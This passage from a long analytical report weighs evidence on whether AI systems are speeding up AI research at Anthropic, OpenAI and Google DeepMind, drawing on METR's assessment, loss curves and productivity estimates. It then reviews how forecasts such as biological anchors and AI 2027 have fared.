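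They didn't expect these experiments to settle the debate, partly because a test at the scale of the best models needs as much compute as training one. The trial of compute budgets would also need many teams, because the results it has to distinguish are close together. By the formula above, a team that lost nine tenths of its chips would still make progress at 32% of its old pace if ρ were 0, and at 28% if ρ were −0.2. Yet progress could speed up without limit if ρ were 0, but only to 32 times today's pace if ρ were −0.2. Cutting chips a thousandfold would give a clearer contrast, 3.2% against 1.0%, but leave little progress to measure.

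Patel and Han have since run a version of the data experiment, in which newer data accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in small models. Davidson argues on the Forethought podcast that data shortages wouldn't stop an explosion.

Other researchers have tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. In July 2026 METR compared agents with people by "expenditure horizon", the budget at which human researchers become the better value. Six agent runs started from a program that trained the model in 85.56 seconds. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, and METR's estimate of human costs implies that $3,000 of human research would speed up training by only about 1.2%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

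Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so even if the agents had been free, those runs would have cost at most 30% less. METR warns that its set-up probably wasted experiments. It also thinks that cheaper runs would hardly have changed the horizons, because the agents ran out of improvements they could find. Agents that know only certain kinds of improvement do well on a small budget and then fall behind people, so running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. This is some evidence that similar copies are a problem, but it comes from only one small task.

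Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on the speedrun's optimiser track in 153 runs of up to eight days. Every run had eight Nvidia H200 chips, so the results allow a comparison of the models but can't show how progress depends on the supply of chips.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the speedrun, and the same amount of time. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test as coordination tools improve would show how quickly that size grows. The fixed time limit matters because a longer test would mix the losses from dividing the work with the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

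## Whether AI systems are already speeding up AI research

Tests such as the NanoGPT speedrun show what AI agents can do on one small task. The companies that build the leading models have better evidence, because they can see how fast their own models improve and how much of the work AI does. Some of this evidence about three of the companies became public in the autumn of 2026.

| Company | Measure | Change in pace | Role of AI |
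|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 2× since October 2025 | About 80% of the current speed-up, by METR's guess |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss | About 7× since February 2026 | Not shown by the data |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | No significant change by October 2026 | "Major factor" in recent gains, according to its chief in November |

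The measures are too different for a ranking. A sevenfold change in the slope of a loss curve could correspond to a small change in what the finished models can do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The Anthropic figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for the work.

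The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could date a model from the day most employees got access to it, so the analysis includes models that Anthropic never released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

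Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They were confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. They thought causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. AI mostly helped people do research. It couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

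Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. The redactions matter most for the 80% figure, since the reasons for it aren't public and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The forum writer dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that another researcher preferred an explanation shown in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

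Anthropic's estimate was similar to METR's. Its public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

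### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's evidence is the loss record that Pachocki published in November. In Cotra and Denain's fit, the slope steepens sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. That figure depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly fourfold to tenfold.

A loss curve can show that pretraining improved, but not why. The early date makes AI assistance an unlikely cause. Better pretraining methods reach a finished model only after a long training run, a delay that dprkay guesses is three to six months. If so, AI systems would have had to transform OpenAI's research by about autumn 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now.

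AI could still be helping to keep the curve steep. dprkay cites an OpenAI chart in which researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use roughly doubled the tokens they used between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 worth a day. That increase came about five months after the curve bent.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

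In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements are compatible. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to maintain its pace, and AI may have supplied the extra effort. AI would then be a major cause of progress without making progress any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, but a few weeks is too short to establish a new trend.

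### Cotra's arithmetic

If AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra measures progress by effective compute, to which training compute and software both contribute. Training compute didn't grow faster, so all the extra progress has to come from software. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute 50 units of progress a year, in log terms. For the total to double to 200 while compute still contributes 50, software has to contribute 150, three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two thirds of the total, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because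 the speed-up may be smaller than METR thinks, or less of it may be due to AI. The calculation assumes that each point on AECI represents the same proportional gain in effective compute.

Improving software takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to √(K·L), where K is experiment compute and L is labour. If AI raises only L, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

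Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to make up for the loss of easy ideas, but they grow only fast enough to sustain the old pace, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the faster one. Cotra guesses that this help now has to be about tenfold.

The growth model gives a rough check on this last step. Suppose that software efficiency used to double every eight months, that it now improves 2.5 times as fast, and that each extra doubling cuts the pace by 29% at a given level of effort. To sustain the faster pace, labour would have to be 6.25 times as productive at the start, about 10 times after four months and about 30 times after a year. Under these assumptions, a tenfold gain in productivity could explain a few months of AI-driven doubling, but not a full year. This fits METR's view that other causes were important at first.

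The result depends strongly on the size of the speed-up. The table assumes that software previously accounted for half of all progress, and it leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Labour has a weight of only one third in the last column, in line with Ho and Whitfill's guess that AI companies spend two thirds of their research money on compute.

| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Software speed-up | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, weight of one third |
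|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 4.1× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 5.8× |
| 1.8× | 2.6× | 6.8× | 18× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 27× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 125× |

The 1.8× row applies if progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3× to 3×. A speedup in that range would imply that labour became 2.6 to 25 times as productive, even with equal weights.

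A tenfold gain in this sense is much better than ten times as many people, since large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside.

### What researchers report

In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

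The productivity gains that AI researchers report from using AI have risen quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites a February 2026 survey in which the median Anthropic researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, the average reported gain was fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, argues that a true fourfold gain would be as useful as every technical employee doing four hours of work each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought a gain that large very unlikely and estimated 1.6-fold. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

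A trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust such reports. Experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. But their inexperience with the tools explains part of the error, and Anthropic's staff have much more practice.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the results were unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate AI's value. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time properly when developers ran several agents at once. It thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

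A later study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), did not require anyone to work without AI. It randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

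This is better evidence than a poll, but it compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also has a single, easily measured score. Research includes decisions such as which direction to pursue, an example Newsroom America gives of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

### Why lines of code are a poor measure

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

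Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else, a standard formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as much research.

In Kwa's calculations, the speed-up for research as a whole depends little on how well extra code can replace other work. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 times, while the speed-up of coding itself ranges from 4.8 to 23 times. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend the time they save on other things, so coding has to become far more than eight times as fast for total code output to rise eightfold. That larger speed-up frees a lot of time, which nearly makes up for code being a poor replacement. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code.

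The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a change when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is padded by that much, the eightfold increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model gives a research gain of around 2. However, output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code when that rise began, so padding is unlikely to explain all of it.

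Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks are linked and a web page for viewing long agent runs. Such code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. After allowing for these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

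By Cotra's arithmetic with equal weights, labour that is 2.5 times as productive would make software improve 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast. That is the low end of METR's range. Kwa's estimate covers only coding in spring 2026, so it doesn't rule out a doubling by October. But if AI was responsible for a doubling, it must have become far more useful over the summer or helped a lot with work other than coding.

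Gains on particular tasks can be much larger. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast, Tom's Hardware reports. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. These results show that the tools improved a great deal, but speeding up one test program is weak evidence of how soon a company can finish its next model.

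### Reasoning training may have reached Anthropic late

Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 on both AECI and Epoch AI's public index, by about as much as OpenAI's did in 2024. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, that could explain the speed-up without AI assistance.

The rate at which models improved doubled once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic. OpenAI led after its rate doubled, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. Two successive doublings across the industry would instead have made the best models improve four times as fast as before 2024.

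This explanation accounts well for the timing and size of Anthropic's break. It also weakens one argument for AI's role, that the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted, and coding agents were then too weak for anyone to credit them with it.

Reasoning training doesn't explain the loss curves, because it leaves pretraining loss almost unchanged, yet OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026. Anthropic's seems to have done the same, though less clearly, according to METR's reading of the curve that Kaplan published on 4 December. Anthropic redacted the evidence that persuaded METR that AI was sustaining the pace by October 2026, so outsiders can't test the explanation against that evidence either.

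### Two years of research released at once

The bend in OpenAI's curve may have a different cause. gw attributes it to ordinary human research that took effect all at once when OpenAI ended a two-year stall in pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described the model known as Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the time of the bend.

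The company could then make further quick gains with computing power it had bought but not yet used for a large pretraining run. Spud and the next big model came five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for a second, larger run without any help from AI. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is established.

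By a rough calculation, a backlog could explain much of the speedup. At METR's fitted rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the bend. If the loss was flat during the two stalled years, spreading that fall over all 33 months gives about 0.04 a year, which is twice the average rate for 2022 to 2025 instead of seven times. GPT-4 alone had cut the loss by about 0.08 compared with GPT-3.5.

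Anthropic's curve gives the backlog explanation some support. METR thinks the bend looks sharper at OpenAI partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. But Anthropic had no obvious backlog, so its modest acceleration needs another explanation. A backlog also runs out eventually, so if OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through several more models, two years of stored-up research will no longer be enough to explain it.

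### A jump from larger models

Anthropic also moved to larger models. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as the company's earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Such an increase in size brings gains sooner, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd thought the most likely explanation for its scores was either an unusually large training run or Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

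dprkay redrew METR's graph to test this idea. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data well. Moving the change of slope to ten weeks after the arrival of an early version gave 1.69. Larger models may therefore account for part of the apparent doubling, but the newer, unreleased models in METR's data make a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone.

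If METR is right that training compute grew no faster than before, it's unclear why Mythos jumped so far ahead. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the old compute trend, while the Opus models released around the same time were below it. Only Anthropic has the figures needed to check this.

The Opus models then improved by about 35 points a year, even faster than the Mythos models' 27 to 29. dprkay thinks part of this was catching up, because Anthropic could train the smaller models on the outputs of the larger ones. At those rates the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones, so at least one of the trends has to change. dprkay's best guess is that AI had roughly doubled the pace by autumn, but that for much of 2026 the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times.

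### Why the measures disagree

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index has a break in trend in early 2026. If AI had made OpenAI's research several times more productive, one might expect its models' test scores to rise faster, as well as their loss to fall faster. Both indexes let models use extra output tokens flexibly, and METR's research note of 5 December suggests that differences in how well models do this explain the mismatch between loss and test scores.

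The balance between this skill and text prediction has varied among OpenAI's models over time. In 2024 and 2025, making better use of long answers could raise scores while the loss barely changed.

This could explain how both records are accurate, but not why faster progress in pretraining should so neatly replace the earlier gains from longer answers. dprkay mentions the more troubling possibility that indexes like this tend to produce straight lines whatever happens, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. The index could then hide a real acceleration. METR's results for Anthropic have a related problem, since Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of the tests.

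### What the speed-up implies about compute limits

If METR is right that AI roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, that result is evidence about the limits on research that speeds itself up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

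He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress at the old rate seems to have added a lot of labour. His view of the second link changed only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the claim that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. But a milder limit, which caps the pace of research at several times today's, would not have shown up yet.

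People who doubt AI's role still have to explain the faster progress. Davidson argues that if labour didn't increase much, a given amount of research must now produce more progress than before, which makes the third link stronger. That doesn't follow if hiring or experiment compute also grew unusually fast. METR ruled out a faster rise in training compute, but its public findings don't rule out unusual growth in hiring or experiment compute, and some of the people it interviewed attributed much of the faster progress to hiring.

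*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats the central finding as significant despite its limits, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson gives the bottleneck finding less weight because METR wasn't confident in it and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Training compute also kept growing over the past year, so we can't infer from that year how fast software would improve if companies had to stop building larger models.

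## What each view predicts and how past forecasts have fared

All five accounts of progress can explain the past decade. Their predictions for the next few years differ more, especially about what would happen if companies could no longer add computing power so quickly. Few supporters of these views have made definite forecasts, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Expected pace | Likely cause of the next burst | What would count against it |
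|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Slows late in the decade, as growth in compute slows | The next large generation of chips and data centres | Progress stays just as fast for years after compute growth has halved |
| New concepts | Slows as developers use up the gains from reasoning training | A way to learn continually, or from few examples | A system built with known methods learns an unfamiliar skill as quickly as a person |
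| Data and engineering | Fast where developers can create good training tasks, with a stall if synthetic data disappoint | A large new source of data | New methods bring most of the gains even when the data stay the same |
| Institutions and tools | Fastest on work that companies can score and current chips can handle | Cheap hardware or a trusted test for a neglected approach | An approach that suits neither current chips nor current tests wins anyway |
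| Progress feeding on itself | Steady or accelerating, even if compute growth slows | AI systems that can run whole research projects | AI does most of the research for years and the pace doesn't rise |

### Slower growth in computing power

In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that compute growth would soon slow because bigger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a new $300 billion chip factory would take four or five. Investors want to see the returns from one project before they pay for the next, so growth slows as projects take longer.

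Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to this delay. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulated delays would push that to about 2035.

There is little sign of a slowdown yet. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the computing power of Google's chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters. However, Epoch AI had allowed for another year or two of fast growth in training compute, because companies could move chips from other uses into training. The slowdown forecast therefore can't be fairly tested until at least 2027.

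The compute view also suggests that the next burst of progress might come with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 systems. Nvidia announced them for 2027, but Nesov expects companies to install most of them only in 2029 (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*).

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. Its model makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute and uses OpenAI's spending projections. AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

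Both dates for the 50% horizon already look too late. The horizon had reached about a working week by November 2026, and a working month is about two doublings longer. It would reach a month by mid-2027 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or by early 2028 at the old one of seven months. Compute growth didn't double when the horizon began to grow twice as fast, so strict proportionality between the two has failed, at least for now.

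### Limits on reinforcement learning and data

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. If the catch-up argument is right, gains should have slowed in 2026 or early 2027.

The capability index shows no such slowdown so far, though faster gains in pretraining could be hiding one. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), one forecaster writes that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expects it to be faster, partly because AI systems have become more useful for AI research.

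Worries about a shortage of data go back further. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a 2022 post by Ajeya Cotra, one reader cited an estimate that developers had about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. Cotra's forecast had assumed that a typical transformative model would need 22 trillion data points. Another reader expected researchers to find ways around the shortage and said they would be surprised if it still seemed as pressing in 2025.

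The second reader was closer to the truth. The Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, nearly five times the supposed supply. But the prediction of a stall is conditional, and synthetic data could still fall short in fields where answers are hard to check.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a related limit, the shortage of "last-mile" data. AI companies can easily record their own research, but not the daily work of a hospital or a factory. They might therefore automate AI research and still lack the data to make their systems useful elsewhere. If so, progress would look much faster inside AI companies than outside them.

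### A possible avalanche in 2027

In November 2026 Pachocki wrote that pretraining could conceivably see an avalanche of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, as mathematics recently had. This forecast relies on the feedback view. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI also aims to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

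Nobody can prove Pachocki wrong when he says only "conceivably". According to overfeed.news, he also made a more definite prediction, that further transformative capabilities should appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. On Cotra and Denain's fitted slopes, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the 2026 rate, but in nearly three years at the earlier rate. Researchers could soon test this prediction if Pachocki said which capabilities he meant.

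His earlier forecast was also vague. At the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, he told reporters that progress had been "surprisingly slow" and to expect extremely significant improvements in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Loss kept falling steeply afterwards, so he was right about the direction.

### What a panel of experts expects

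Outside forecasters expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

The definition of AGI required a commercial system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also couldn't cost more than five times as much as human labour. The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

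The dates assume that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. If it happens this century, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065.

It is too early to check those dates, but the panel's short-range forecast was too slow. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

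An earlier forecast from the same panel also seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems with a prize of $1 million each. Claude and Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026, about 14 years before that deadline. Few people who gave a 60% chance can have expected a proof so soon, though giving that chance to something that then happens isn't wrong.

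### The wall of late 2024

In late 2024 many people in the field concluded that pretraining had stopped producing large improvements, because new models seemed only slightly better than GPT-4 and developers appeared to be running out of new text. This argument rested mainly on the data view, though it also suited people who thought the field needed a new idea.

The claim was roughly right about OpenAI at the time. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the claim failed as a prediction within about 15 months, when the loss began to fall much faster. Raschka had already rejected it in 2025, and the flat stretch now looks more like a long pause than a permanent limit.

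Companies' actions were also a poor guide. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining. But OpenAI was then partway through the two years of research that led to GPT-5.5.

The claim that progress would hit a wall seems to have failed because people treated the training recipe as nearly fixed. Fresh text may be as scarce as they thought, but Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how much the recipe could still improve. Magic, a small AI company, reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the training compute, for roughly $500,000.

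Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this for its own models. Raschka would like to see those models' losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs.

### Biological anchors

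Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, the best-known forecast based on the compute view, predicted when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explains that the economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain, to estimate how much training compute such a system would need. She then calculated when a developer could afford that much, allowing for larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. The median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

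Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs with later data. She was close on spending and the price of compute, but she expected software efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and software accounts for roughly three quarters of that error in log terms. At those rates, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 12 years to close instead of 22.

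Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source had compared six image-recognition networks and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two and a half years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Astral Codex Ten argues that the source was misleading, since AlexNet's level of performance had become easy to reach and efficiency improves faster on harder tasks.

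In her 2022 update, Cotra raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason, which fits the feedback view, was that she now thought automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, without first automating the rest of science. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

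Changing the inputs similarly shifts the forecast of a later model by Tom Davidson, which adds feedback from automated research to Cotra's method. *Takeoff Speeds Update* replaced the model's growth rate for effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with Epoch AI's figure of about 12-fold. This moved the forecast date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. A higher estimate of what AI could already do moved it to about 2030.

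In that update's central scenario, AI could automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic reported 26% in August, although its figure measures work that AI completed with only high-level supervision.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* criticises Cotra's method, not just one input. It argues that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, but averaging doesn't help if some have no connection to the answer. One of her anchors was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, more than 90% of which took place in nematode worms. Astral Codex Ten had argued that the extreme anchors hardly matter, because keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days, barely changes the forecast. The essay replies that the nematode estimate should have cast doubt on the others, because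 the same process produced them all.

Cotra's software input was plainly wrong, and correcting it brings her forecast close to the dates many people now give. But agreement with current opinion doesn't validate her method. Nobody will know whether her compute requirement was right until transformative AI exists, and her median date for that is still 24 years away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the concept view to criticise the forecast. He expected people to find a new paradigm long before the 2050s if existing methods were too slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right to expect earlier dates, but no new paradigm has appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, so whether he was right about a new paradigm depends on what counts as one.

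### A forecast that was too fast

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, relied on the feedback view. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and superintelligence follows around the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the same team, compared the predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that this takeoff would come later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. It gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding as 2029 and Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s.

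The forecast assumed the wrong pace of progress for 2025, when AI was not yet doing much of the research. The grading couldn't test the feedback loop, because the loop was supposed to take effect later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecast dates slightly earlier.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will probably also prove too fast. The company used the term for systems that match Nobel prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance, using its own more precise definition. METR's October assessment found that AI still mostly helped people do research at Anthropic, which also suggests that the forecast is too fast.

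### Why past trends fit every view

A model's fit to past data, which forecasters often cite in its defense, is weak evidence for any of the five views because compute, software efficiency, research staff, data and spending all grew together. *AI 'time horizons' are mostly not about time* similarly argues that the fairly straight line over time in METR's graph reveals no deeper mechanism.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, software efficiency grows threefold, and the capability index rises by 14 points a year. Three explanations fit equally well:

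| Explanation | Points per tenfold rise in compute | Points per tenfold rise in software efficiency | Yearly gain so far | Yearly gain if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Both equally | 10 | 14.7 | 14 | 10.5 |
| Software alone | 0 | 29.3 | 14 | 14 |

The last column assumes that compute growth halves in log terms and software keeps improving at the same rate. The three explanations then give very different forecasts, but nothing in the earlier record favours one over the others. Real inputs aren't perfectly correlated, so a statistical fit can separate their effects a little. But if two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error for each effect is about seven times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

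*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reports that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The paper's main forecasting model leaves out researchers and predicts that halving compute growth would halve growth in the horizon. A version that includes researchers predicts that horizon growth would fall by about 45%. The similarity between the two predictions depends on assumptions about how much researchers matter, which can't be inferred from the trend.

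The same paper gets around this problem by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which holds the recipe fixed. A single slope relating compute to the time horizon explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This is good evidence that more compute helps when nothing else changes, but it doesn't show what makes recipes better.

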